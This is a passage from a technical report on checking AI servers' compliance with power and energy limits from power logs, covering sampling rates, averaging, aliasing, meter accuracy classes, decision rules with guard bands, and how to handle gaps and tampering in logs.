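Without an energy counter, the verifier must estimate energy by adding up power readings. Errors tend to cancel over a long log, but the verifier needs fast sampling to guarantee a limit on the total error. If two equal readings are $D$ seconds apart, the true average between them can differ from the readings by up to $LD/4$, half the possible error in the peak. Suppose the example server's readings add up to 7.9 kWh in an hour, against a budget of 8 kWh. If $L = 40$ kW per second, the verifier needs a reading every 10 milliseconds to be certain of compliance, or 360,000 readings in the hour, compared with two if the server had an energy counter.

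Roeder, Altmeyer and Grelck (2022), in *Can we trust our energy measurements?*, tested how energy estimates worsen as sampling slows. They used an Odroid-XU4, a small single-board computer that drew about 3 W on average, and recorded its power 4,000 times a second while it ran nine benchmark programs. Varying the inputs, processors and clock speeds gave 842 combinations, and they ran each one 50 times. They then discarded readings to imitate slower meters, so only the sampling rate changed.

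At one reading per second, the largest error in energy was 80%. It fell below 0.5% only at 500 readings per second. In statistical tests, the rate at which every combination gave results equivalent to the full recording was 30 readings per second for a tolerance of 20%, 350 for 1%, and 600 for 0.5%.

These rates probably don't apply to a month of GPU power. The Odroid programs ran for between 0.9 and 48 seconds, so their starts and ends mattered a great deal. Sampling once a second missed almost all of the last second of one 3.98-second program. Of the slower recordings, 98.9% gave too little energy, which also suggests that the ends of the runs were a problem. If the only problem had been peaks falling between readings, some readings should have landed on peaks and given too much. However, Roeder and colleagues report that correcting for the missing last reading would still leave a significant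 error, and that long runs were affected too. The study is good evidence that one reading per second is too few for a program that runs for a few seconds, but weaker evidence about a billing period of millions of seconds, where the start and end are a tiny part of the total.

Results from data-centre GPUs are more favourable for long periods. *Wattchmen* (2026), which models the energy that GPU programs use, reports that adding up Nvidia's power readings gave a total within 1% of the GPU's energy counter. This supports the method of adding up readings, but it doesn't show that the sensor is accurate, because both figures could share the same faults. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) studied GPU clock speed, which also fluctuates. The researchers recorded it once a second for 3,000 seconds on an Nvidia GB200, then kept only one reading every 5 to 30 seconds. They concluded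 that dropping the other readings made no material difference to averages over several minutes or more.

The partial intervals at the start and end of a period are easy to include if the log also covers the time just before and after it. The study of desktop Grace Blackwell machines estimates the power at each boundary by interpolating between the readings on either side.

### What averaging hides

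Faster logging does not recover a peak that the meter has already averaged away. If the example server jumps from 9 to 11 kW for 50 milliseconds, the one-second mean rises only to

$$0.95 \times 9 + 0.05 \times 11 = 9.1 \text{ kW}.$$

Logging this average every 10 milliseconds would produce a hundred rows per second, none higher than 9.1 kW.

For a regular fluctuation, the loss depends on how the length of the cycle compares with the averaging window. If power rises and falls as a sine wave $f$ times per second and the meter averages over $\tau$ seconds, the meter multiplies the size of the swing by

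$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|.$$

This factor is close to 1 when the window is much shorter than a cycle. It is zero when the window contains a whole number of cycles, because every window then has the same mean. The table shows how much of a swing remains:

| Averaging window | 26-second cycle | 2.5-second cycle | 1-second cycle | 0.2-second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
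| 0.5 s | 100% | 94% | 64% | 13% |
| 1 s | 100% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The first two cycles are the slowest and fastest batch turnovers that Wang and colleagues measured in steady inference. A one-second average therefore preserves most of this pattern, though it would flatten the short burst of prefill within each cycle more strongly. (A pattern that isn't a sine wave is a sum of several, and the meter shrinks each by its own factor.)

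Averaging doesn't weaken a peak check if the windows are short and leave no gaps. Suppose the meter reports back-to-back averages over 50 milliseconds, and two in a row are 9 kW. A peak raises these averages least if it falls on the boundary between the windows and power drops at the maximum rate on both sides. Even then, the peak can't exceed $9 + L\tau/2 = 10$ kW, the same bound as for instantaneous readings 50 milliseconds apart. An energy counter that updates quickly enough can supply such averages.

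### Readings that fall in step with the workload

A meter must take more than two readings per cycle to record a regular fluctuation at its true frequency. With fewer, the log shows a slower fluctuation that never happened. This is called aliasing, and it affects fluctuations faster than half the sampling rate, a limit known as the Nyquist frequency. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a load that fluctuates 0.9 times per second. A meter that reads it once a second records a fluctuation of 0.1 times per second.

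Aliasing can also mislead a verifier about whether a server stays within its limit. Suppose the example server repeats a five-second cycle, drawing 11 kW for one second and 8 kW for the other four. It exceeds its 10 kW cap twelve times a minute and averages 8.6 kW. If the logger takes a reading every five seconds, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle. Depending on that point, the log shows either a constant 8 kW, which hides the breaches and makes the average 7% too low, or a constant 11 kW, which makes the average 28% too high.

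Changing the interval to 5.1 seconds produces a different error. Each reading falls a tenth of a second later in the cycle than the one before, so about ten readings in a row are at 11 kW, followed by about forty at 8 kW. The average and the share of time above the cap are both correct. But the log appears to show one excursion of about 50 seconds every four minutes or so, when the server actually made dozens of one-second excursions. A rule that penalized long excursions more heavily than short ones would produce the wrong penalty. Real inference is less regular, so perfect alignment is unlikely to last, but a verifier can't rely on that without knowing the workload.

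Several parts of the measuring system can cause aliasing, and the slowest limits how fast a fluctuation the log can capture. McDaniel and colleagues tested this with programs that switched AMD chips on and off at different speeds. The chips' energy counters update every millisecond, so in theory they can follow fluctuations up to 500 times a second, but the logger could not read them that fast because it was collecting 24 sensor values from the four GPUs in each server. On the MI250X, errors began when the on-off cycle was shorter than about 4 milliseconds, and on the MI300A they began at longer cycles. HPE's slower sensors often missed changes shorter than their 100-millisecond update interval, however often the logger polled them.

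A common remedy is an anti-alias filter, which removes fast fluctuations before the meter takes its readings. This prevents false slow patterns and is harmless when measuring total energy. But when checking a peak cap, the filter, like averaging, removes the brief spikes the verifier is looking for.

### Sampling at random times

Taking readings at random times keeps them from falling in step with the workload, and it doesn't require a limit on how fast power can change. Such readings can put an upper bound on the share of time power spent above a cap, but they can't show that it never exceeded the cap.

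Suppose power was above the cap for a fraction $p$ of the period. An instantaneous reading at a random moment misses all the excursions with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent readings all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If none of the $n$ readings is above the cap, the verifier can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest value that remains is

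$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Random sampling suits a limit on total time above a cap. If a rule allows 60 seconds per hour above 10 kW, or 1/60 of the time, about 180 random readings with none above the cap are enough. That averages one reading every 20 seconds, compared with the 72,000 per hour needed for the strict peak cap. The verifier can also divide the hour into 180 slots of 20 seconds and take one reading at a random moment in each. This gives at least as strong a guarantee and avoids long gaps in the log.

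The confidence level means that an operator who spent exactly 60 seconds above the cap would produce 180 readings with no exceedance about one time in twenty. The test is also inconclusive for many compliant operators. A server that spends 30 seconds per hour above the cap is well within its allowance, but 180 random readings will include at least one exceedance about 78% of the time. With one exceedance, the upper limit on $p$ rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the verifier would have needed about 285 readings to confirm compliance.

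Over longer periods, a small fraction can still be a lot of time. If none of 3,000 random readings over a 30-day month exceeds the cap, the server was above it for at most 0.1% of the month, or 43 minutes. Those minutes could be one long excursion or thousands of short ones. The readings have to be instantaneous rather than averaged, and their timing has to be independent of the workload, which is easiest to arrange if the verifier picks the times at random.

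### The slowest meter that can detect training

Some rules restrict what the hardware does rather than how much power it draws. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site that may run inference but not a large training run, and asked how good a meter on the site's incoming power must be to distinguish the two. In large training runs, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second (0.5 to 1.5 times a second in the simulation). The simulated inference has no regular cycle, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

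To find the rhythm, their detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second stretches (longer at the slowest sampling rates) and calculates how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency in each stretch. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from one stretch to the next, allowing for slow drift because the pace of a real training run drifts. They set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would raise a false alarm.

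With 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings per second, the detector found nearly all the training runs. With one reading per second the detection rate fell to 0.33, and with one every two seconds the detector did no better than chance. Averaging also lowered the detection rate. At 20 readings per second, the rate was 0.94 with half-second averages but 0.32 with one-second averages. The formula for averaging explains the drop, because a one-second window removes a rhythm of one cycle per second, while a half-second window leaves 64% of it. A meter that logs one-second averages is therefore unsuitable for this rule, though it would be fine for an energy budget.

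Two readings per second are enough here because the detector doesn't have to catch any particular event. A training run repeats its cycle about 300 times in five minutes, so the evidence accumulates. A peak cap needed twenty readings per second because a single excursion between two readings is not recorded.

The figure of two readings per second depends on the simulated meter having no anti-alias filter. At that rate the Nyquist frequency is one cycle per second, and the faster half of the training rhythms lies above it. Without a filter, aliasing moves those rhythms to lower frequencies that the detector also searches, so it still finds them. A meter with a sharp filter would remove them. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that such a meter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole range, which extends to 1.7 cycles per second. The site's electrical equipment can also weaken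 the signal before it reaches the meter. When the simulated equipment suppressed at least 90% of the fluctuation near the middle of the range, detection fell to between 0.45 and 0.63.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would trigger about three alarms a day at a site that only runs inference. For longer monitoring, the researchers combine the windows into one test with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole monitoring period. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms. Deliberate concealment can reduce detection, but the most effective strategies they tested made training considerably less efficient.

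All of these detection rates come from synthetic data. The simulated training follows a published model whose parameters come from measurements of GPUs and data centres, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. Real inference can also use power in a regular cycle. The fastest batch turnover that Wang and colleagues recorded repeats 0.4 times per second, which is within the range that the detector searches. Many servers working independently would probably smooth out this cycle in the power measured at the site entrance, but a large batch job that synchronises them might preserve it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that periodic inference could trigger the detector, so an alarm means that the site's power use had a regular cycle, which could come from training or inference. Until someone repeats the test with a meter at a working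 data centre, two readings per second is best treated as a minimum for the meter, not a rate that guarantees detection.

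## How does measurement error change the verdict?

Because of measurement error, a reading too close to a limit proves neither compliance nor breach. Billing meters can be accurate to a fraction of a percent, while the GPU board sensors that Yang and colleagues tested were mostly within 5%. For the example server's 10 kW cap, readings within 50 watts of the cap are inconclusive if the error is 0.5%, and readings within 500 watts are inconclusive if it is 5%.

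### The undecided strip

Suppose a reading $R$ can differ from the true power $P$ by at most a fraction $e$ of $P$. The true power then lies somewhere in the range

$$\frac{R}{1+e} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{R}{1-e}.$$

The server is certainly within a cap $c$ if the top of this range is no higher than $c$, that is, if $R \le (1-e)\,c$. It is certainly over the cap if the bottom of the range is above $c$, that is, if $R > (1+e)\,c$. With a 5% error and a 10 kW cap, readings up to 9.5 kW show compliance, readings above 10.5 kW show a breach, and readings in between are inconclusive. With a 0.5% error, only readings between 9.95 and 10.05 kW are inconclusive.

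The verdict holds if the robustness margin (the distance from the reading to the limit) is larger than the meter's error. With a 10 kW limit and a meter accurate to within 5%, a reading of 9.4 kW has a margin of 0.6 kW and an error of at most about 0.5 kW, so the verdict stands. A reading of 9.8 kW has a margin of only 0.2 kW, and the true power could be 10.3 kW, so the verdict could be wrong.

Applied to the clock hour whose margins an earlier section worked out, the two meters give these verdicts, assuming that the readings are frequent enough:

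| Condition | Logged value | Limit | 5% error | 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 9.8 kW | 10 kW | Undecided | Compliant |
| 15-minute average, fixed windows | 9.0 kW | 9 kW | Undecided | Undecided |
| 15-minute average, sliding windows | 9.8 kW | 9 kW | In breach | In breach |
| Energy in the clock hour | 7.9 kWh | 8 kWh | Undecided | Compliant |

The better meter is accurate enough to determine whether two more of the four conditions are met. No real meter could determine this for the fixed-window average, because the average is exactly at the limit.

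Measurement error and the gaps between readings both use up the margin between the readings and a peak cap. Suppose the cap is 10 kW and power changes by at most 40 kW per second. Exact readings of 9 kW show compliance if they are at most 50 milliseconds apart. With a 5% error, the true power at each reading could be 9.47 kW, so the readings have to be at most 26 milliseconds apart. If the readings are 9.5 kW, the true power could already be at the cap, so no sampling rate is fast enough to show compliance.

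### Accuracy classes of billing meters

Billing meters have accuracy classes, numbered by the largest percentage error allowed under reference conditions. IEC's *Electricity metering equipment* (2020) covers classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S for meters that connect through transformers, as meters for large loads usually do. The S means the meter must also be accurate at very low currents. A companion standard covers classes 1 and 2, according to the standards publisher iTeh. Its newer edition adds class 0.5, according to NMi (2021), a Dutch company that tests meters. The European standard published by SIST (2022) has classes A, B and C, which correspond roughly to 2%, 1% and 0.5%.

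| Meter | Error limit | Undecided strip around 10 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0.1S | 0.1% | 9.99–10.01 kW |
| Class 0.2S | 0.2% | 9.98–10.02 kW |
| Classes 0.5S, 0.5 and C | 0.5% | 9.95–10.05 kW |
| Classes 1 and B | 1% | 9.9–10.1 kW |
| Classes 2 and A | 2% | 9.8–10.2 kW |
| GPU board sensor | About 5% in tests | 9.5–10.5 kW |

For a site with a 400 MW grid contract, a class 0.2S meter leaves a 1.6 MW range around the limit where compliance is uncertain. An error of ±5% would widen that range to 40 MW, enough to power a sizeable data centre undetected.

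These classes apply to energy, so they can support checks on an energy budget or a 15-minute average, but they don't cover how accurately a meter records a 50-millisecond peak. The IEC limits also apply to type tests, which check a meter's design rather than every meter in service. A meter's class also excludes errors in the transformers that feed a large meter. A 0.5% meter behind transformers with a combined 0.5% error could be wrong by about 1%.

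### Decision rules and guard bands

Often nobody can guarantee a maximum error. A laboratory instead states a standard uncertainty $u$, which is the standard deviation of the values that the true quantity might plausibly have. The verdict then becomes a matter of probability. The usual guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, which treats conformity assessment in general, from resistors to waste water. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the quantity, the probability that it is within an upper limit $c$ is

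$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - R}{u}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the GPU sensors' 5% represents two standard uncertainties, so that $u$ is 2.5% of the reading. A reading of 9.8 kW then means a 79% probability that the server was within its 10 kW cap.

Somebody has to decide whether 79% is enough. A decision rule is a documented statement of how measurement uncertainty will count when a verifier accepts or rejects something. Many decision rules use a guard band, the interval between the limit itself and the reading at which the verdict changes. The guide describes three common rules:

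- Simple acceptance has no guard band. A reading of 10 kW or less passes, and anything higher fails.
- Guarded acceptance moves the pass mark below the limit, which makes it less likely that a server in breach passes.
- Guarded rejection moves the pass mark above the limit, which makes it less likely that a compliant server fails.

A verifier who uses both kinds of guard band, and gives no firm verdict between them, gets the three verdicts used here.

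The width of the band depends on how much risk the parties accept. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts and measuring equipment, requires a 95% probability for either verdict by default. According to the Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), this normally means a guard band of 1.65 standard uncertainties, down from two in earlier editions. The factor is 1.65 rather than the familiar 1.96 because only errors in one direction can put the true value on the wrong side of the limit. For the example server, readings up to about 9.6 kW would pass, and readings of about 10.4 kW or more would show a breach.

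A heavier penalty calls for a wider band. In an example from OIML, police who use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% should issue tickets only from 107 km/h if they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit. By the same formula, a verifier using the GPU sensors would need a reading of about 10.8 kW to be 99.9% sure that the limit was broken.

For a given meter, reducing one kind of wrong verdict increases the other. The guide gives the example of a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. A small guard band inside the limits catches nine of the ten but also rejects seven of the 90 good ones, so almost half of the rejected resistors are fine. Only a more accurate meter can reduce both errors at once.

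### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A stated error of 5% can mean two very different things once a verifier starts adding readings together. Suppose eight GPU sensors each read the same power, and each has an independent random error of 5%. Some will read high and others low, so the errors partly cancel, and the error in the total is

$$\frac{5\%}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.8\%.$$

If the 10 kW cap applied to the sum of the eight readings, the undecided strip would shrink to about 9.82–10.18 kW, at the same confidence level as the original 5%. This reduction is statistical, so all eight sensors could still read 5% high, though this would be very unlikely.

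An error that all eight share does not shrink at all. If the manufacturer calibrated them against a faulty reference that made every sensor read 5% low, the total is also 5% low. Intermediate cases are common. If the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the total of $n$ equal sensors is

$$5\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, this is 2.9% for eight sensors, and it never falls below 2.5% however many sensors the verifier adds.

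Whether an error cancels also depends on what the verifier averages over. Yang and colleagues found a steady error on each Nvidia card that differed from card to card, so it should largely cancel across a hall of GPUs, but averaging a year of readings from one GPU would not reduce it. If a sensor's error instead varied independently from second to second, averaging 900 readings over 15 minutes would reduce a 5% error to about 0.17%. McDaniel and colleagues found a consistent gap of about 9% between two sensors on AMD hardware, which adding more chips would not remove. Only calibration or a correction can deal with errors that averaging doesn't remove, and OIML's guide assumes that all known significant errors have already been corrected.

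Separating the two kinds of error can also resolve an undecided verdict. Suppose the example server may not change its power by more than 1 kW in a second, and two readings a second apart are 8.0 and 8.8 kW. If each reading could be wrong by 5% independently, the true change could be as large as 1.6 kW, so the log can't show whether the server complied. If the 5% is a constant calibration error, both readings are wrong by the same proportion and the true change is at most 0.84 kW, so the server complied.

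*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes work by Finkbeiner and colleagues on checking programs in which every reading has the same unknown offset, plus noise that varies from one reading to the next. The paper applies the same idea to time stamps, which may all be late by the same amount and also jitter individually. According to the paper, simpler checkers, which rely only on robustness margins, may return "undecided" even when the readings settle the question.

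### False alarms over a year

A small risk of a false alarm in each check becomes a large one over many checks. A year has 35,040 quarter-hour windows. If an operator runs exactly at its average-power limit and each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the verifier should expect about 35 false alarms a year. At the 5% risk that ISO 14253-1 allows by default, it should expect about 1,750. Operators who stay well below the limit will cause far fewer.

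Such false alarms can outnumber real ones. If the operator exceeded the limit in ten windows and the check caught all ten, 35 of the 45 alarms would still be false, so a verifier who fined the operator for every alarm would impose 35 unjustified fines.

The figure of 35 is an average, and the pattern of alarms depends on the kind of error. With independent random errors, most years would have between about 23 and 47 alarms. With a constant calibration fault, about one meter in a thousand would raise an alarm in every window and the rest would never raise one. Thousands of alarms from one meter may therefore look like overwhelming evidence when a single fault caused them all.

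One remedy is to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole year below 5%, rather than setting the risk for each window separately. The verifier can do this by allowing each window a risk of 0.05/35,040, or about 1.4 in a million, even if the errors in different windows are related. This widens the guard band from 3.1 to 4.7 standard uncertainties. With a 9 kW limit and a standard uncertainty of 1%, the verifier would raise an alarm at about 9.44 kW instead of 9.29 kW, and so would miss more small breaches. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution far into its tail, but a meter that occasionally glitches will produce more extreme readings than that distribution predicts.

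Another remedy is to confirm each alarm before treating it as proof of a violation. OIML's guide includes a screening test for a banned steroid in farm animals, in which a suspect sample goes on to a confirmation procedure. A verifier could likewise compare each alarm with a second meter, since checking the first meter's record again would not help. If the second meter's errors are independent and it also has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, both meters would raise a false alarm in the same window about once in 29 years.

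Measurement error affects peak caps more, because the verifier tests every reading. Suppose the example server draws a steady 9.8 kW and its meter has a random standard uncertainty of 0.1 kW. About 2.3% of readings would be above the 10 kW cap. At 20 readings per second, simple acceptance would fail this compliant server within a few seconds and produce about 1,600 false alarms in an hour.

Measurement error also makes it hard to certify compliance over a whole year. If each window has only a 95% chance of being within the limit, and the errors are independent, the chance that every window complied is close to zero.

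### Checking a program's energy budget in advance

Error has the same effect when the energy figure comes from a model instead of a meter. *Interval-based Resource Usage Verification by Translation into Horn Clauses* (Lopez-Garcia, Darmawan and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that checks, before a program runs on a small embedded processor, whether it will keep to an energy budget. The tool uses a model of how much energy each machine instruction uses to derive lower and upper bounds on the program's energy use for each input size, taking its branches and loops into account. The program provably meets the budget if the upper bound is within it, and provably breaks the budget if the lower bound exceeds it. Otherwise, the tool can't determine whether the program meets the budget.

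Their main example is an audio equalizer, which adjusts the loudness of different frequency bands. More filter banks give finer control but use more energy. The tool proved that up to seven banks would meet a budget of 122 nanojoules per run of the filter and that eight or more would exceed it. The researchers then assumed a 10% error in the energy model, which moved the bounds apart and left the case of seven banks undecided. A developer who needed a guarantee would have to use six banks or get a better energy model.

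Bounds can also be too loose for reasons unrelated to measurement. For a sorting program, the tool's lower bound grew linearly with the length of the list but its upper bound grew exponentially, so the tool could not decide whether the program met a budget that grew with the cube of the length. When a verifier estimates part of a server's power from a model, the model's inputs may be inaccurate and its bounds may also be needlessly wide.

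### Who should bear the doubt?

If a rule must produce a pass or a fail, it has to resolve readings in the undecided strip against either the operator or the verifier. The table compares three ways of doing this for the 10 kW cap and a meter with a 5% error.

| Rule | Readings that pass | Highest true power that could pass | Lowest true power that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator must show compliance | Up to 9.5 kW | 10.0 kW | Just over 9.0 kW |
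| Simple acceptance | Up to 10 kW | 10.5 kW | Just over 9.5 kW |
| Verifier must show a breach | Up to 10.5 kW | 11.1 kW | Just over 10.0 kW |

Counting measurement uncertainty against the operator makes most sense when exceeding the limit could harm others, for example by overloading a grid. The operator can avoid failing by drawing less power or buying a better meter. It gives up half a kilowatt of its allowance with a 5% meter but only 50 watts with a 0.5% meter, which gives it a reason to measure accurately. However, some operators who stayed within the limit will fail.

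The argument for placing the doubt on the verifier is that nobody should be penalised for a meter's error. Police allow a margin before issuing a speeding ticket for the same reason. But if the operator owns the meter, it can benefit from the meter's inaccuracy. An operator who knows that its meter reads 5% low can draw 11 kW without showing a breach. European rules address this problem for billing meters by forbidding designs that exploit the permitted error or systematically favour one party.

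Simple acceptance splits the doubt between the two sides and is easy to apply. It leaves measurement uncertainty out of the verdict, and it is the default in TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022), the published policy of a large testing company. But a reading right at the limit has about a 50% chance of giving the wrong verdict, however good the meter is. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule without a limit on the uncertainty as well. If a rule with a 10 kW limit also required a meter accurate to 0.5%, no server drawing more than about 10.05 kW could pass, which would be good enough for many purposes.

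Under ISO 14253-1, the rule depends instead on who is trying to prove what. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, uncertainty always counts against the party that is verifying and therefore making the measurement. A supplier who wants to prove that a part conforms must get a value inside the limit by the width of a guard band, and a customer who wants to prove that it doesn't must get a value outside the limit by the width of a guard band. A reseller can therefore be unable to prove either a fault to its supplier or conformity to its own customer.

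This principle gives the measuring party a reason to measure well, but it doesn't transfer directly to AI hardware, where the operator often supplies the readings and the verifier only checks them. Counting the uncertainty against the verifier would then remove the operator's reason to improve the meter. It seems better to count it against whoever chooses the meter: the operator if the log comes from its own sensors, and the verifier if it installs its own sealed meter. Fines could still require proof of a breach. An operator whose readings fall in the strip would get neither a certificate nor a fine, but the rule could require it to install a more accurate meter before the next period.

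## What must a log contain to count as evidence?

An outsider should be able to tell from the log what each number measured, which periods have no readings, and whether anyone has changed the record. Even an accurate meter produces weak evidence if its readings have no units, if some are missing, or if the operator can edit them before the verifier sees them.

### The fields a checker needs

The table lists the fields that a verifier needs for limits like those on the example server, with a mistake that each one prevents.

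| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Reading and unit | A program takes milliwatts for watts |
| Meter's serial number and sensor field | The operator submits readings from a less busy server, or mixes smoothed and instantaneous power |
| Measurement boundary | 7.6 kW at the GPU boards passes for the server's total draw, which is 10.3 kW at the wall |
| Time stamp and clock source | A wrong clock moves energy from one clock hour into another |
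| Actual sampling interval | A late reading hides a peak that the nominal interval would have ruled out |
| Averaging window | A 0.2-second burst at 700 W appears as 236 W |
| Calibration date and result | The verifier has no error bound, so no reading supports a verdict |
| Counter resets | Subtracting readings from either side of a reset gives too little energy |
| Software and driver versions | An update changes the averaging window, and recorded peaks change with it |
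| Row number | A deleted row may leave no trace |

The sensor field can vary even within one dataset. The main serving logs of Wang and colleagues record smoothed power every 100 milliseconds, but one of their example traces records instantaneous power every 20 milliseconds. They report the field number and polling rate, so readers can avoid mistaking the sharper peaks in that trace for a change in the workload.

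Redfish, a server management standard from the industry body DMTF, already includes many of these fields. According to a sensor manual from the hosting company Selectel, a reading can include its averaging interval, a flag showing whether the sensor collected enough readings to fill that interval, and the date of the last calibration. DMTF's *Sensor.v1_12_0* also distinguishes physical sensors from values that software calculates. OpenBMC's *Sensor v1* requires the server to record when someone resets a sensor's running totals.

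However, a server may leave the averaging and calibration fields empty. The manual also lists the calibration offset, a correction that the server applies to every reading, as a value that users can change. If a server allows this, an operator could set the offset to minus 500 W and make every later reading 500 W too low. A log should therefore include the offset and every change to it.

Benchmark organisers ask for similar details. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, asks anyone who uses several power meters to explain how they combined the readings and synchronised the clocks. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, allows a power analyser to set its measuring range automatically in a trial run but requires a fixed range in the test itself, because switching ranges can spoil the measurements.

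### Missing readings

A verifier must detect a gap before it can deal with it. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* combines two methods for detecting gaps. Each source numbers its rows consecutively, so if row 1,002 arrives without row 1,001, the verifier knows that row 1,001 is late or lost. Numbering alone can't reveal rows lost at the end or a source that has stopped sending, so each source also sends a short report at fixed times with its highest row number so far. One report per period is enough, no matter how many readings the source takes.

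The paper also proves that if someone can suppress messages and a condition depends on evidence from at least two sources, any checker that always gives a firm verdict by its deadline will sometimes be wrong. In tests on a swarm of surveillance robots, a simpler checker falsely reported three times that all was well, while the paper's design never did. A verifier checking last month's power log has no such deadline and can wait for late rows, but waiting won't recover rows the operator has deleted.

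Once the verifier has located a gap, the safe approach is to consider everything that could have happened during it. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this approach. It replaces each gap with the set of all records that could have filled it and each imprecise value with a range, then carries the ranges through the calculation. Any firm verdict is then correct whatever happened during the gap. The method requires the verifier to know the range of possible values and when the gap began and ended.

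For power, the range runs from zero to the most that the hardware can draw, which is 12 kW for the example server. A two-minute gap therefore adds between 0 and

$$12 \text{ kW} \times \frac{2}{60} \text{ h} = 0.4 \text{ kWh}$$

to the energy recorded during the rest of the hour. The verifier checks both ends of this range against the 8 kWh budget:

| Recorded outside the gap | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Verdict |
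|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 kWh | 7.5 kWh | 7.9 kWh | Compliant |
| 7.8 kWh | 7.8 kWh | 8.2 kWh | Undecided |
| 8.1 kWh | 8.1 kWh | 8.5 kWh | In breach |

The last row shows why missing data matter less for proving a breach than for proving compliance. The gap can only add energy, so genuine surviving readings that exceed the limit are enough to prove a breach. To prove compliance, the verifier has to account for the whole hour. With 7.5 kWh recorded, the log could have had a gap of up to 2.5 minutes and still shown compliance, but with 7.8 kWh recorded, the gap could have been no longer than one minute.

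Software that fills gaps in a log with guesses can give a definite verdict when the log leaves the case undecided. In the 7.8 kWh case, a program that treats missing readings as zero would pass the server. A program that fills the gap with the average of the other 58 minutes, about 8.07 kW, would get a total of 8.07 kWh and fail it. The second guess is more plausible, but neither is evidence. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses the more careful approach of estimating the probability that the missing part contained a violation. Such an estimate might be reasonable if the gaps are accidental. It would be unsafe if the operator can choose when the logger fails, because the server may then behave very differently during the gap.

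A 15-minute window that contains the same two-minute gap still provably meets the 9 kW average limit if the other 13 minutes average no more than about 8.5 kW. But the log cannot show that the server stayed under the 10 kW peak cap, whatever the other readings are, because two minutes is ample time for the server to reach 12 kW and come back down.

Gaps don't have to affect everything that follows. Leucker and colleagues give the example of a running sum that becomes unknown during a gap but is exact again after the next reset. The clock-hour budget likewise resets every hour, so a gap at 2:20 doesn't affect the verdict for the hour starting at 3:00.

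They also warn that a calculation can lose precision when it combines several steps, even if each step is as precise as possible. Suppose a program finds a 15-minute average by subtracting two values of the running energy total, and the log has a two-minute gap before the window. Each value is uncertain by 0.4 kWh. If the program treats these uncertainties as unrelated, it will report that the average could be off by 1.6 kW in either direction. But both values include the same gap, so the uncertainty cancels and the average is exact. A verifier who gets an undecided verdict should check whether the calculation caused it.

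An undecided verdict may also become firm later, as missing entries arrive. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) notes that earlier work on auditing incomplete logs did not address how to update verdicts when this happens. A verifier could reissue the verdict whenever a late row narrows the range, and keep the earlier version. Logs can also conflict, a problem that Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2012) address alongside missing data in *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs*. If two meters on the same cable differ by more than their combined error, at least one is faulty, and a verifier who can't tell which should issue a firm verdict only if both readings support it.

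### Bridging a gap with an energy counter

An energy counter that kept running while the logger was down can settle the 7.8 kWh case. If the counter rose by 0.15 kWh between the last reading before the gap and the first one after it, the hour's total is 7.95 kWh, which is within budget, while a rise of 0.25 kWh makes the total 8.05 kWh, which is over. A meter accurate to 0.5% is good enough to establish either result. The counter can't show whether the server stayed under its peak cap, because 0.15 kWh in two minutes is an average of 4.5 kW, which could include a burst at 12 kW.

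If the counter restarts during the gap, it gives only a minimum for the energy used in that time. If it reads 0.1 kWh after the gap, the server used at least that much but may have used more before the restart. The total for the hour is then between 7.9 and 8.2 kWh, and the verdict is still undecided. A restart usually appears in the log as a drop, but if the counter had also restarted shortly before, it can climb past its old value before the next reading, so no drop appears. A GPU log should therefore include the time of each driver reload, which resets Nvidia's energy counters.

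Some hardware, such as Nvidia's GB10, has no energy counter. On hardware that has one, the counter can disagree with the power readings. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user reported that an idle GPU drew about 32 W, or about 160 joules every five seconds, but its counter rose by only 70 to 100 joules in that time. One user's report is weak evidence about GPUs in general, but a verifier can catch such a mismatch if the log contains both power and energy.

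### What thinning removes

Operators often thin old data to save storage, replacing all the readings in an interval with one or a few numbers. Chronosphere, a monitoring service, by default keeps only the last reading of a quantity such as power in each interval. Suppose the example server draws 8 kW for five minutes, except for ten seconds at 11 kW. The last reading is most likely 8 kW and the mean is 8.1 kW, so only the maximum, 11 kW, reliably shows that the server breached its peak cap.

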